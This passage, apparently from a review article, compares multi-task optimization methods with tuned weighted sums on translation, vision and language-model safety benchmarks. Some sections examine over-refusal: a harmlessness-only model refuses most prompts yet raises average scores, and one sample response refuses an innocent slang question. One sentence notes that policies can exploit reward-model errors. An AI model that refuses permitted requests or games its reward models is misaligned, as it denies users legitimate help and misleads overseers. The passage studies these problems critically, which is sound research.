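Some early evidence came from CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, each treated as a task. In 2018 Sener and Koltun reported an average error of 8.25% for MGDA, compared with 9.62% for a sum of the losses. In 2020 Yu and colleagues reported 8.69% for PCGrad and 8.95% for MGDA. The 2021 CAGrad paper reported improvements over the earlier gradient methods. By then researchers commonly assumed that a weighted sum was the weaker choice whenever gradients conflict.

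### Fifty-four models for one front

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether specialized multi-task methods reach any trade-off that a tuned weighted sum misses. In their main experiments, a network translated from English into French and one other language (Chinese, German or Romanian). They kept the network small, at 120 million parameters, so that the languages would compete for capacity, which should favour the specialized methods.

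For the weighted sum, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points and trained each mixture at six learning rates, for a total of 54 models per language pair. They compared the resulting front with MGDA, PCGrad, two methods that rebalance the tasks during training (GradNorm and IMTL), and random loss weighting, which repeatedly draws new weights. All methods used the same optimizer, batch size, number of steps and range of learning rates.

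None of the specialized methods beat the front. With French and Chinese, and with French and German, each ended up on it, so a developer could have got the same result from a fixed mixture. In most runs, the weights that PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and IMTL computed during training hardly changed, so these methods behaved much like weighted sums, which may explain the result.

Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. A single mixture, with roughly 30% Romanian, was best for both languages on new sentences. The specialized methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse.

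Each method reaches a different trade-off between languages, so the ranking depends on how much each language counts. MGDA beats PCGrad if French counts for 90% of the score, but loses to it if French and Chinese count equally. The best fixed mixture beats both methods in either case. Reporting a single average can therefore make one method look better than another when they have only reached different points on the same Pareto front.

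MGDA was also slower, training at 4.8 steps per second compared with 11.5 for the weighted sum. At about MGDA's speed, a weighted sum could train a network with four times as many layers, and that network's front was better for both languages. However, the weighted-sum sweep of 54 models takes nearly four times as much computing time as tuning MGDA at six learning rates. The sweep produces a whole front, but a developer who would accept any reasonable compromise might prefer MGDA's single point.

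On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with two tasks, the weighted sums again formed the front, and the specialized methods fell well short of it. On CelebA, the original advantage disappeared. These are the average errors, including the earlier figures as Xin and colleagues list them:

| Source | Sum of losses | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62% | 8.25% | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95% | 8.69% |
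| Xin and colleagues, validation data | 8.73% | 9.24% | 8.89% |
| Xin and colleagues, test data | 9.23% | 9.53% | 9.35% |

Researchers use validation data to choose settings, so scores on that data tend to be too good. Xin and colleagues found that many published CelebA figures look like validation results, and they suspect that earlier researchers also tuned their baselines too little. Across six papers, MGDA's error ranges from 8.25% to 10.82%, a spread nearly twice as large as its original advantage over the sum.

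These experiments are a weaker test of whether weighted sums miss part of the front. Most have two tasks, and in the small linear networks that Hu and colleagues analysed, the front never has a dent with two tasks. The front for CelebA's 40 tasks could have one, but comparing average errors wouldn't reveal it, because a model in a dent never has the best average.

### A plain sum with ordinary regularization

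*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that developers often don't need to tune the weights at all. They can add the losses with equal weights, as long as they also use ordinary regularization to reduce overfitting. Examples are a penalty on large parameters, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and early stopping (keeping the version that did best on validation data).

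Kurin and colleagues compared specialized multi-task methods with a plain sum of the task losses on overlapping handwritten digits, CelebA, Cityscapes and Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns 10 or 50 tasks by reinforcement learning. No specialized method consistently beat the sum. The confidence intervals overlapped, although the CelebA experiment had only three runs per method and could have missed a small difference.

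Earlier papers had reported that PCGrad beat the plain sum on the robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues improved the plain sum with standard techniques, including a better way of putting the rewards on a common scale, and it then matched PCGrad on 10 tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher. A 50-task run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

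PCGrad did better in a later rerun. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained each method with 10 random seeds, and PCGrad was one of the two best of five methods. However, they used each method's published settings instead of tuning all the methods equally. PCGrad's lead on 50 tasks also shrank a lot under a newer set of reward functions, which gives the tasks similar scales. That fits Kurin and colleagues' suspicion that PCGrad helps partly by evening out differences in scale, which a developer can do with less computation.

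Kurin and colleagues think the specialized methods act partly as regularizers. When they removed dropout and the parameter penalty on CelebA, training on the plain sum of the losses soon fitted the training data almost perfectly, then did worse on new photographs. The specialized methods overfitted later, much like a plain sum with a penalty. One reason is that MGDA and PCGrad can stop early, at a Pareto-critical point. With more than two tasks, PCGrad also projects the gradients in random order, which adds noise. Late in training, the gradient of the summed loss was largest for MGDA and IMTL, so they had stopped short of its minimum.

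They call this a partial explanation, and the Romanian results are evidence against it. Overfitting was the main danger there, and the specialized methods were worse at limiting it than a well-chosen fixed mixture was.

The two studies also disagree about Cityscapes, where one loss is about ten times as large as the other. Equal weights were good enough in Kurin and colleagues' experiments, but most of Xin and colleagues' best models were trained with a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss. One possible reason is that Kurin and colleagues could pick a different checkpoint for each measure, so their scores may combine results that no single model achieved.

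### When there are many weights to choose

*AutoScale* (2025) accepts that tuned weighted sums match or beat specialized methods in many studies, but notes that finding the weights takes several training runs. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. For six objectives, trying every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 would take 3,003 runs.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, used a population-based search to reduce the compute needed to tune the weights. They trained 12 networks in parallel, each with different loss weights. Every five passes through the data, they replaced the parameters and loss weights of the worst quarter of the networks with those of the best quarter, then randomly changed the copied loss weights. Finally, they trained a new network with the loss weights the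 search had found.

On DomainNet, which has images in six styles such as photographs and sketches, searched weights gave a small network an average accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 42.8% for both CAGrad and PCGrad. The two gradient methods were at a disadvantage because they were designed for several tasks, not for one task on several kinds of image. On CelebA, searched weights, equal weights and CAGrad were within 0.1 points. Royer and colleagues also found that the ranking of the weights stayed much the same as networks grew, so a developer could search with a small network first.

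Gradient methods also need a lot of memory and computation when there are many tasks. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates that, for 136 tasks and a model with 3 billion parameters, PCGrad would need 816 gigabytes to store the gradients, 9,180 projections per step and more than 17 days for one pass through the data.

A sweep over the weights is practical for a small model with one capability objective and one safety objective. It becomes less practical if the developer gives each kind of harm its own weight, or if a single training run already uses most of the budget.

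### A gain from the order of training

Several of the researchers behind the translation study soon found a method that does beat fixed weights. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) trained first on the language with more data and then on a mixture of both. For French and Romanian, they trained for 400,000 steps on French and then 50,000 on the mixture. They tried nine mixtures and several learning rates, as they did for the fixed weights.

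Training on one language first produced better Romanian than any fixed mixture, with little loss in French. French and Hindi gave a similar result, even though they have less in common. The method brought no gain when both languages had plenty of data, as with French and Chinese.

A dent in the Pareto front doesn't explain the improvement. Weighted sums can miss a compromise between two models if it lies in a dent, but not the best score on a single task, because putting nearly all the weight on Romanian would favour the model with the best Romanian. The new models also did worse than the fixed mixtures on the training data, where the weighted sum is minimized, and did better only on new sentences.

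Repetition explains much of this. The best fixed mixture for Romanian had 40% Romanian examples. Over 450,000 steps of 1,024 examples, the network would go through the Romanian data about 300 times but the French data only about 7 times. It starts to overfit Romanian while it still has French to learn. In the two-stage method, the best Romanian share was 50%, but this stage lasted only 50,000 steps, or about 42 passes through the Romanian data. The network also starts the second stage with skills from French that help with Romanian.

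Choi and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Restarting the learning rate partway through training on a fixed mixture didn't produce the same gain, and neither did more dropout. Training on Romanian alone in the second stage made the network forget French and gave worse results on Romanian than training on the mixture did.

They also tried the method on a model with 13 billion parameters and five languages, where English had 16,745 times as much text as the smallest language. It did best on four of the five, including English. A full sweep would have taken too much compute at that size, so the result shows an improvement over only one sensible fixed mixture rather than a whole Pareto front.

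The method is a form of staged training in which the second stage keeps some of the old data, as replay does. The result may carry over to safety training, because safety data are usually scarce compared with capability data. But it comes from translation models, which had no safety objective and don't have to learn when to refuse.

### Has the verdict held for large models?

Xin and colleagues' result has mostly held up so far, although the studies with larger models tested fewer weights than they did. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with up to 1 billion parameters on text in several languages or from several sources. The gradients rarely conflicted, so PCGrad had little to correct and did about as well as ordinary mixing. Including every source in each batch also worked better than switching between sources from step to step, whether at random or in rotation.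 This is evidence against alternating training, at least for learning from text.

Changing the mixture during training did help. Li and colleagues propose a method that gives each source a share based on the size and noise of its gradient, and it beat all the fixed mixtures they tried. However, *Aioli* (2024) reports that earlier methods for choosing the mixture each did worse than simple stratified sampling on at least one dataset, despite using extra training runs. Its own adaptive method beat stratified sampling on all six datasets, but by an average of only 0.27 points of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

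Low conflict between ordinary texts is weak evidence about safety training, where two objectives can favour opposite responses to the same prompt. Preference training is closer to that case. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) used DPO to train the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and creates them. The gradients of the two objectives were almost perpendicular, but those for creating images were 11 to 14 times as large. A method that rebalanced the gradients during training settled at a weight of about 0.93 on answering questions, and fixing the weight at 0.93 from the start worked equally well. PCGrad didn't help. Most of the differences were too small to be significant, and no method improved the images, so there was hardly a trade-off on which to compare the methods.

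Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the premise behind these methods in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* Their small model draws a grid of coloured cells from a description and answers questions about it. Average accuracy over both tasks was 81.4% for a plain sum, 82.0% for PCGrad, 81.8% for CAGrad and 69.4% for MGDA, each over nine runs. Removing progressively more of the conflict between the gradients did not change the result. The model trained with MGDA drew perfectly but answered only 39% of the questions correctly, against 63% for the plain sum. MGDA favours the shorter gradient, and the gradient for drawing had become far shorter than the one for answering questions.

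Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) provide the most favourable recent evidence for gradient methods in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to modify molecules, with three rewards for each molecule. This resembles safety training more than translation does, because all the rewards apply to the same output. The share of molecules that met all three criteria rose from 23.5% with a fixed weighted sum to 54.1% with a multi-objective method. But an average of three rewards doesn't directly measure whether a molecule meets all three criteria, so a different fixed objective might have narrowed the gap.

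Khosrowshahli and colleagues' other results were mixed. One method improved an image model with five objectives but harmed a version with three. In image classification, most of the gain came from giving rare and common classes equal weight in a plain sum. They compared individual models rather than whole Pareto fronts, so none of these results contradict the finding about tuned weighted sums.

### What a fair comparison needs

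These studies suggest some rules for comparing training methods, including those for capability and safety:

- Researchers should train the weighted sum at many weights and compare the new method with the whole front. If it beats only one weight, it may just have stopped at a different compromise.
- Every method should get the same tuning budget, and the search for weights should count toward it. Learning rates need particular care. Xin and colleagues simulated studies that each try three learning rates, every one ten times the last. Depending on which three a study happened to try, its best result varied six to seven times as much as it did between random seeds.
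- Each method needs several seeds, because gaps as small as the one between PCGrad and the plain sum on the coloured grids can be chance. Seeds alone aren't enough, since a badly tuned baseline can be reliably bad.
- The runs should be long enough to converge. A method that takes longer steps can lead early and fall behind later, as clipped CAGrad did in RACO's toy problem. Where long training causes overfitting, researchers should choose the stopping point for every method by the same rule on validation data and report results on separate test data.
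- All methods must face the same version of the task. One Meta-World comparison put a method called MOORE 17 points ahead of another, soft modularization, on 10 tasks. McLean and colleagues found that the two figures came from different reward functions. With the same newer rewards, soft modularization was ahead by about 2 points.

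## Which methods have done best in language-model experiments?

RACO and GAPO, two Pareto gradient methods, did slightly better than a weighted sum in their developers' tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, but neither was compared with a weighted sum tuned as thoroughly as the one in Xin and colleagues' translation experiments. Methods that change the weights or the rewards during training have also beaten fixed weights, but mostly on mathematics problems.

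| Method | Largest model | Objectives | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACO | 4 billion parameters (8 billion for summaries) | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Learned reward and cost models, GPT-5.1 |
| GAPO | 7 billion | Helpfulness and harmlessness | The reward and cost models used in training, GPT-4o |
| PAMA | 7 billion | Harmlessness and longer responses | Learned reward model |
| Hypervolume-guided and gradient-based weights | 8 billion | Accuracy, brevity and clarity; accuracy and security | Automatic rules |

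### RACO on harmful questions

Chen and colleagues trained four models on BeaverTails, which has separate labels for the more helpful and the more harmless response in each pair. The models were the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They first fine-tuned the base versions to answer questions. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which also trains directly on preference pairs but adapts the weights during training.

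They trained each method at five weights and scored the responses with a learned reward model and a learned cost model. RACO generally had the better front. At three of the weights, GPT-5.1 also compared the responses in pairs, with instructions to consider both objectives but put harmlessness first. These are RACO's win rates against the weighted sum:

| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen, instruction-tuned | Qwen, base | Gemma, instruction-tuned | Gemma, base |
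|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 64.5% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| 0.8 | 53.0% | 53.6% | 54.8% | 70.5% |

Chen and colleagues don't say how many prompts GPT-5.1 judged, but every win rate they report is consistent with 83 prompts if ties count as half a win. They took their judging instructions from *Safe RLHF*, which has a set of 83 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. With 83 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 5.5 points, so a rate has to reach roughly 61% before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and only three of the 12 rates do. Detecting a true win rate of 55% four times out of five would take about 780 prompts.

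The rates are more convincing taken together, since 10 of the 12 are above 50% and the average is 56.8%. But the 12 comparisons probably share the same prompts, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would appear again in a second run. Against AMoPO, the rates averaged 60.1% and ranged from 43.4% to 78.9%.

RACO may also have won some comparisons by reaching a different point on the same Pareto front. When helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, RACO's correction protects the losing objective, so it should make the model more harmless than the developer asked for. A judge that puts harmlessness first would prefer that model. A weighted sum with slightly more weight on harmlessness might then do equally well. The Gemma results fit this explanation, since RACO's win rate was highest at 0.8, but the Qwen results don't.

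Chen and colleagues' sample responses show how much depends on what the judge considers a good answer. In one example, a user says they plan to break an annoying person's bicycle brakes. The response from AMoPO's model calls this a great plan. The weighted-sum model's response advises against it, but adds that the other person may not know how to fix brakes. RACO's response also advises against it and suggests talking to the person. Most people would consider RACO's response the best of the three.

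In another example, a user asks for slang terms for adult films. RACO's model, trained with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, refuses at length and offers vocabulary from film criticism instead. Chen and colleagues count this response as a success because it is safer and still informative, but a user who wanted the meaning of a word would probably consider it an excessive refusal.

RACO also had a tuning advantage. Chen and colleagues set its constant $c$, which controls the size of the correction, to 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for both base models. The weighted sum has no such constant. Trying several learning rates for the weighted sum on each model would have made the comparison more even.

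### What a better front meant for summaries

RACO's results on Reddit summaries look clearer. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on two objectives, preferring summaries that people had rated highly and preferring short ones. The objectives conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, where the higher-rated summary was also the longer one. Across five weightings of the objectives, RACO had the outermost Pareto front on both models.

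The measure they used has a property that changes what this result means. For each pair of summaries in a validation set, let $z$ be the log-probability that the model gives the higher-quality summary minus the log-probability that it gives the other one. The quality score is the average of $\sigma(z)$. If the shorter summary is also the better one, the pair adds the same $\sigma(z)$ to the conciseness score. If the objectives disagree, it adds $\sigma(-z)$ instead, and

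$$\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$$

However a model ranks the disputed pairs, each one therefore adds exactly 1 to the two scores combined. If 60% of the validation pairs are disputed, and $a$ is the average of $\sigma(z)$ on the rest, the average scores satisfy

$$J_{\text{quality}} + J_{\text{conciseness}} = 0.6 + 0.8\,a$$

The disputed pairs determine where a model lies along the front, but only the undisputed pairs can push the front outward. RACO's front was better because its models had learned more from the pairs on which the objectives agree. That is a real gain, but it isn't evidence that RACO resolves conflicts better. On undisputed pairs the correction points roughly the same way as the weighted gradient and makes the step longer, so a higher learning rate might give a weighted sum some of the same benefit. (The Adam optimizer would cancel part of this effect.)

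Chen and colleagues also compared quality with faithfulness to the original post, using summaries the models wrote for 2,000 test posts. RACO again had the better front on both models, with the largest lead at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The identity above doesn't apply here because two separate learned models scored the summaries.

### GAPO, Safe RLHF and the missing baseline

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied BeaverTails' preference labels in the RACO experiments. They used the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF* and reversed the sign of the cost, so that higher is better for both scores. These are the results on about 8,200 test prompts:

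| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p$ = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p$ = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

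Fast RL starts with equal weights on the two rewards and changes them during training. With $p = 1$, GAPO beats Fast RL, MGDA and Safe RLHF on both objectives. Its four-point lead over MGDA in harmless responses is far too large to be sampling error with this many prompts, but it could still reflect random variation between training runs, because the table gives one result for each method.

The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative than it looks, because Li and colleagues set its limit on the average cost at 0 and the starting model was already well below that. They suspect that the multiplier therefore fell quickly, leaving harmlessness with little weight, and conclude that the method may stop improving safety too early. But the limit is only meant to enforce a required minimum of safety. A developer who wanted more would set a stricter limit, as the original Safe RLHF researchers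 did after their first round.

The Safe RLHF run also did not produce the most helpful model possible within the limit. GAPO's model meets the same limit and scores 7.48 for helpfulness, compared with 5.02 for the Safe RLHF model. Longer training or a better step size for the multiplier might have closed that gap, so the result is weak evidence against required minimums.

The table leaves out the most obvious baseline, a weighted sum with fixed equal weights. Li and colleagues summarize each method by the plain average of its two scores, which is what such a sum maximizes, apart from the KL penalty. They include weighted sums in a separate test of P-GAPO, the variant that accepts weights from the developer. P-GAPO did better in most cases when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both had better fronts than rewarded soups. They tested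 only four weights per method, so a few more weighted sums near the middle might have filled the gap.

GAPO also led on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, which Li and colleagues hadn't used for training. With $p = 1$ it scored 12.56 for helpfulness and 9.82 for harmlessness, compared with 10.90 and 8.22 for MGDA. Training on helpfulness alone had given the highest helpfulness score on the original prompts, but it gave only 9.44 on these.

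### Scores that reward refusing

The model that Li and colleagues trained only for harmlessness refuses most prompts. It still has a higher average score than the starting model (2.92 compared with 2.06), so a developer who looked only at the average would consider it an improvement.

This happens because harmlessness scores range from −11.77 to 13.05 across the table and helpfulness scores only from −7.21 to 9.52, so harmlessness has more influence on the average. Rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1 reverses the order, with the starting model averaging 0.56 and the refusing model 0.50. GAPO with $p = 1$ stays ahead with or without rescaling.

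Unnecessary refusals are harder to detect when every test prompt tries to provoke harm, because refusing is often the right answer to such prompts. A model that also refuses innocent requests can still score very well. If GPT-5.1 judged RACO on the 83 prompts from *Safe RLHF*, RACO's win rates would not reveal this problem. Li and colleagues guarded against it in a second evaluation, judged by GPT-4o, by measuring helpfulness on 129 ordinary requests and harmlessness on the 83 provocative prompts.

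The GPT-4o evaluation is also useful because the reward and cost models that scored the table had supplied the rewards in training, and a policy can raise such scores by exploiting the models' mistakes. GPT-4o rated GAPO with $p = 1$ above Safe RLHF, as the learned models had, which makes that result more credible. But it rated $p = 1$ far above $p = 2$, while the learned models had scored the two versions almost equally, with $p = 2$ slightly ahead on Anthropic's prompts, so differences as small as the one between their scores for the two versions depend on the judge.

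An average score can also hide how unsafe a model still is. According to the cost model, the best GAPO model gave harmful responses to 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. Many developers would not release such a model, even though it is the best compromise in the table.

Neither study tested mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Their results show how well the methods balance helpfulness against harmlessness, but a model could keep its helpful manner while losing some of its ability to reason. The ALRIGHT paper did include a test of general knowledge, and no method consistently led on it.

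### Changing weights and rewards during training

Lu and colleagues argue that training should focus more on the objectives with the most room left to improve. They propose two methods, one for developers who have chosen weights for the objectives and one for those who haven't.

Hypervolume guidance keeps the developer's weights. After each training step, it tests the model on validation data and calculates $\Delta HV$, the hypervolume that the new model adds to the best models found so far. It then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

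$$f = 0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta HV)$$

If the model adds nothing, $f$ is 0.5, and if it adds a lot, $f$ approaches 2.

Since $f$ multiplies every reward equally, it doesn't change the balance between the objectives and acts more like a temporary change in the learning rate. It should have almost no effect with the usual form of GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Both the difference and the standard deviation are multiplied by $f$, so $f$ cancels out.

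The other method, gradient-based weighting, does change the balance. For each objective $i$ it calculates

$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$$

which is large if a step on that objective would raise the sum of all the objectives. It then multiplies the weight $w_i$ by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

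With two objectives, the rule becomes much simpler. If $g_C$ and $g_S$ are the gradients for capability and safety, then $I_C = \lVert g_C \rVert^2 + g_C \cdot g_S$ and $I_S = \lVert g_S \rVert^2 + g_C \cdot g_S$. The dot product appears in both, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled, and each step multiplies the ratio $w_C/w_S$ by

$$e^{\eta(\lVert g_C \rVert^2 - \lVert g_S \rVert^2)/\mu}$$

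The weight moves toward the objective with the longer gradient, whether or not the gradients conflict, while MGDA favours the objective with the shorter one. In the earlier example with $g_C = (1, 0)$ and $g_S = (-2, 1)$, equal weights already make capability fall. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, one update raises the weight on safety from 0.50 to 0.60, so capability falls faster.

This rule could be risky for safety training. A model that rarely does harm has a small safety gradient, so the weight shifts toward capability. If the model then becomes less safe, the safety gradient grows and should pull the weight back. But the proof that the weights stay within bounds requires the step sizes for updating them to shrink over time, so a correction late in training would be slow. The scale of the rewards also matters, since multiplying the safety reward by 10 multiplies $\lVert g_S \rVert^2$ by 100.

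### Fixed weights did better in another table

Lu and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-8B, using problems from MATH500. They gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 for accuracy, for brevity (being shorter than the average of earlier responses) and for clarity (using explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second"). They tried three reinforcement learning algorithms: GRPO, REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method) and RLOO (which compares each response with the others in its group). They also tested three sets of fixed weights, which favoured accuracy, balanced all three objectives, or favoured brevity and clarity.

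These are the GRPO results for hypervolume guidance:

| Weights | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, guided | Tokens, fixed | Tokens, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring accuracy | 83.2% | 85.0% | 701 | 619 |
| Balanced | 83.2% | 82.5% | 687 | 683 |
| Favouring brevity and clarity | 83.7% | 84.0% | 650 | 731 |

If Lu and colleagues used the usual form of GRPO, each row compares two runs of nearly the same method, and the differences of up to 1.8 points and 82 tokens would mostly reflect variation between runs. Sampling error alone could explain the accuracy gaps, because the standard error would be about 1.7 points even if the test used all 500 problems, and some of those were used for training.

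Across the three algorithms and three settings, hypervolume guidance raised accuracy by 0.6 points and lengthened responses by 9 tokens on average. It was better on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. Two of these four comparisons used REINFORCE, but its results varied so much that Lu and colleagues trained each version three times and reported the run that converged fastest.

Gradient-based weighting seems to have a clearer lead. With GRPO, it matched or beat all three fixed settings on every objective. But Lu and colleagues changed several training settings to suit this method. They let the learning rate shrink over time, removed the KL penalty from the rewards and practically switched off PPO's limit on the size of each update. The fixed-weight results for this test are much worse than those in the hypervolume test, presumably because of these changes. Here are the fixed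 weights that favour brevity and clarity, under both sets of training settings:

| Algorithm and method | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed, original settings | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |
| GRPO, fixed, new settings | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| GRPO, gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |
| REINFORCE, fixed, original settings | 77.8% | 676 | 98.5% |
| REINFORCE, fixed, new settings | 75.5% | 1,361 | 82.5% |
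| REINFORCE, gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 86.8% |
| RLOO, fixed, original settings | 83.0% | 565 | 96.7% |
| RLOO, fixed, new settings | 83.0% | 824 | 94.0% |
| RLOO, gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 98.0% |

With GRPO, fixed weights under the original settings did about as well as gradient-based weighting. With REINFORCE, balanced fixed weights under the original settings reached 79.8% accuracy with 872 tokens and 99.4% clarity. These responses were almost as accurate as those from gradient-based weighting, and much shorter and clearer. The change in training settings therefore affected the results more than the method for choosing weights.

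Lu and colleagues made a fairer comparison on other data and models by using the same constant learning rate for every method. Both of their methods again gave better Pareto fronts than fixed weights on algebra problems and with models from the DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama families. These results are stronger evidence for changing weights or rewards during training than those in the main tables.

All these fronts consist of checkpoints, versions of the model saved during a single run. They show what a developer could pick from that run, but not what the method would produce at other weights. Noise can also improve a front. The front keeps every checkpoint that no other checkpoint dominates, so a method whose scores fluctuate has more chances to produce a lucky one.

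The tables then report the average scores over each front, which can penalize a better front. Suppose one run yields a single checkpoint that scores 8 for capability and 8 for safety, while another yields that checkpoint and one that scores 10 for capability and 2 for safety. The second front is better because it adds an option, but it averages 9 for capability and only 5 for safety. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that better averages don't guarantee a better front, and they also publish plots of the fronts.

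### Why PAMA's results conflict

A method's ranking can depend heavily on who tests it, and PAMA is an example. A model trained with GRPO and Lu and colleagues' version of PAMA solved only 36% of the MATH500 problems, compared with at least 83% for fixed weights. Its responses averaged 1,936 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048, so many were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The results with REINFORCE and RLOO were similar.

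He and Maghsudi, who developed PAMA, had reported the opposite. They compared it with a fixed weighted sum and a faster version of MGDA in three tests. They trained GPT-2 with 125 million parameters to write long, positive film reviews, a 1.5-billion-parameter version to write long, funny responses, and LLaMA-2 7B to write long, harmless ones. PAMA did best overall in all three tests, and in the film-review test this held across eight runs. Training was also steadier with PAMA than with the other methods, particularly on LLaMA-2.

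The results may disagree largely because the experiments used different objectives. All of He and Maghsudi's tests rewarded longer responses, while Lu and colleagues rewarded shorter ones. Rewarding length also conflicts little with rewarding harmlessness, because a long refusal scores well on both. The LLaMA-2 test therefore doesn't show whether PAMA can keep a model helpful while making it safer.

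PAMA's rule is also poorly suited to rewards of 0 or 1. It reinforces a response by its smallest advantage, counting negative advantages as zero. With GRPO or RLOO, an advantage compares a response with the rest of its group, which had eight responses in these tests. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage for accuracy is zero. Each response's smallest advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing about brevity or clarity from that group either. Adding a third objective makes it more common for the model to learn nothing from a group.

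Lu and colleagues had to write their own version because He and Maghsudi's code wasn't public, so a mistake or a poor choice of settings is another possible cause. Similarly, where PAMA beat the weighted sum on both objectives in He and Maghsudi's experiments, the weighted-sum run may have needed more training or better settings.

### Secure code and genuine conflicts

One experiment by Lu and colleagues comes close to combining capability with safety. In SafeSQL, a model writes programs that look up information in a database. Accuracy means the program retrieves the right results, and security means it resists injection attacks, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for ordinary text, such as a name. With Qwen3-8B, both of the team's methods gave better trade-offs than fixed weights, and gradient-based weighting did best.

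Unlike the harmlessness scores, this kind of security doesn't usefully reward refusal, since a program that retrieves nothing fails on accuracy. But accuracy and security also conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do. The standard defence against injection is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, and a program that does this can still retrieve the right results. The best solution to most tasks is therefore both accurate and secure, so the experiment mainly tests how quickly a method finds such solutions, rather than how it handles tasks where improving one objective worsens the other.

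Lu and colleagues' other results suggest that changing the weights or rewards helps less in those cases. When they trained Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mathematics objectives, shorter responses consistently reduced accuracy, and both methods brought only limited gains. The researchers suggest that these models may lack the capacity to learn all the objectives, or that pretraining may already have brought them close to their limits.
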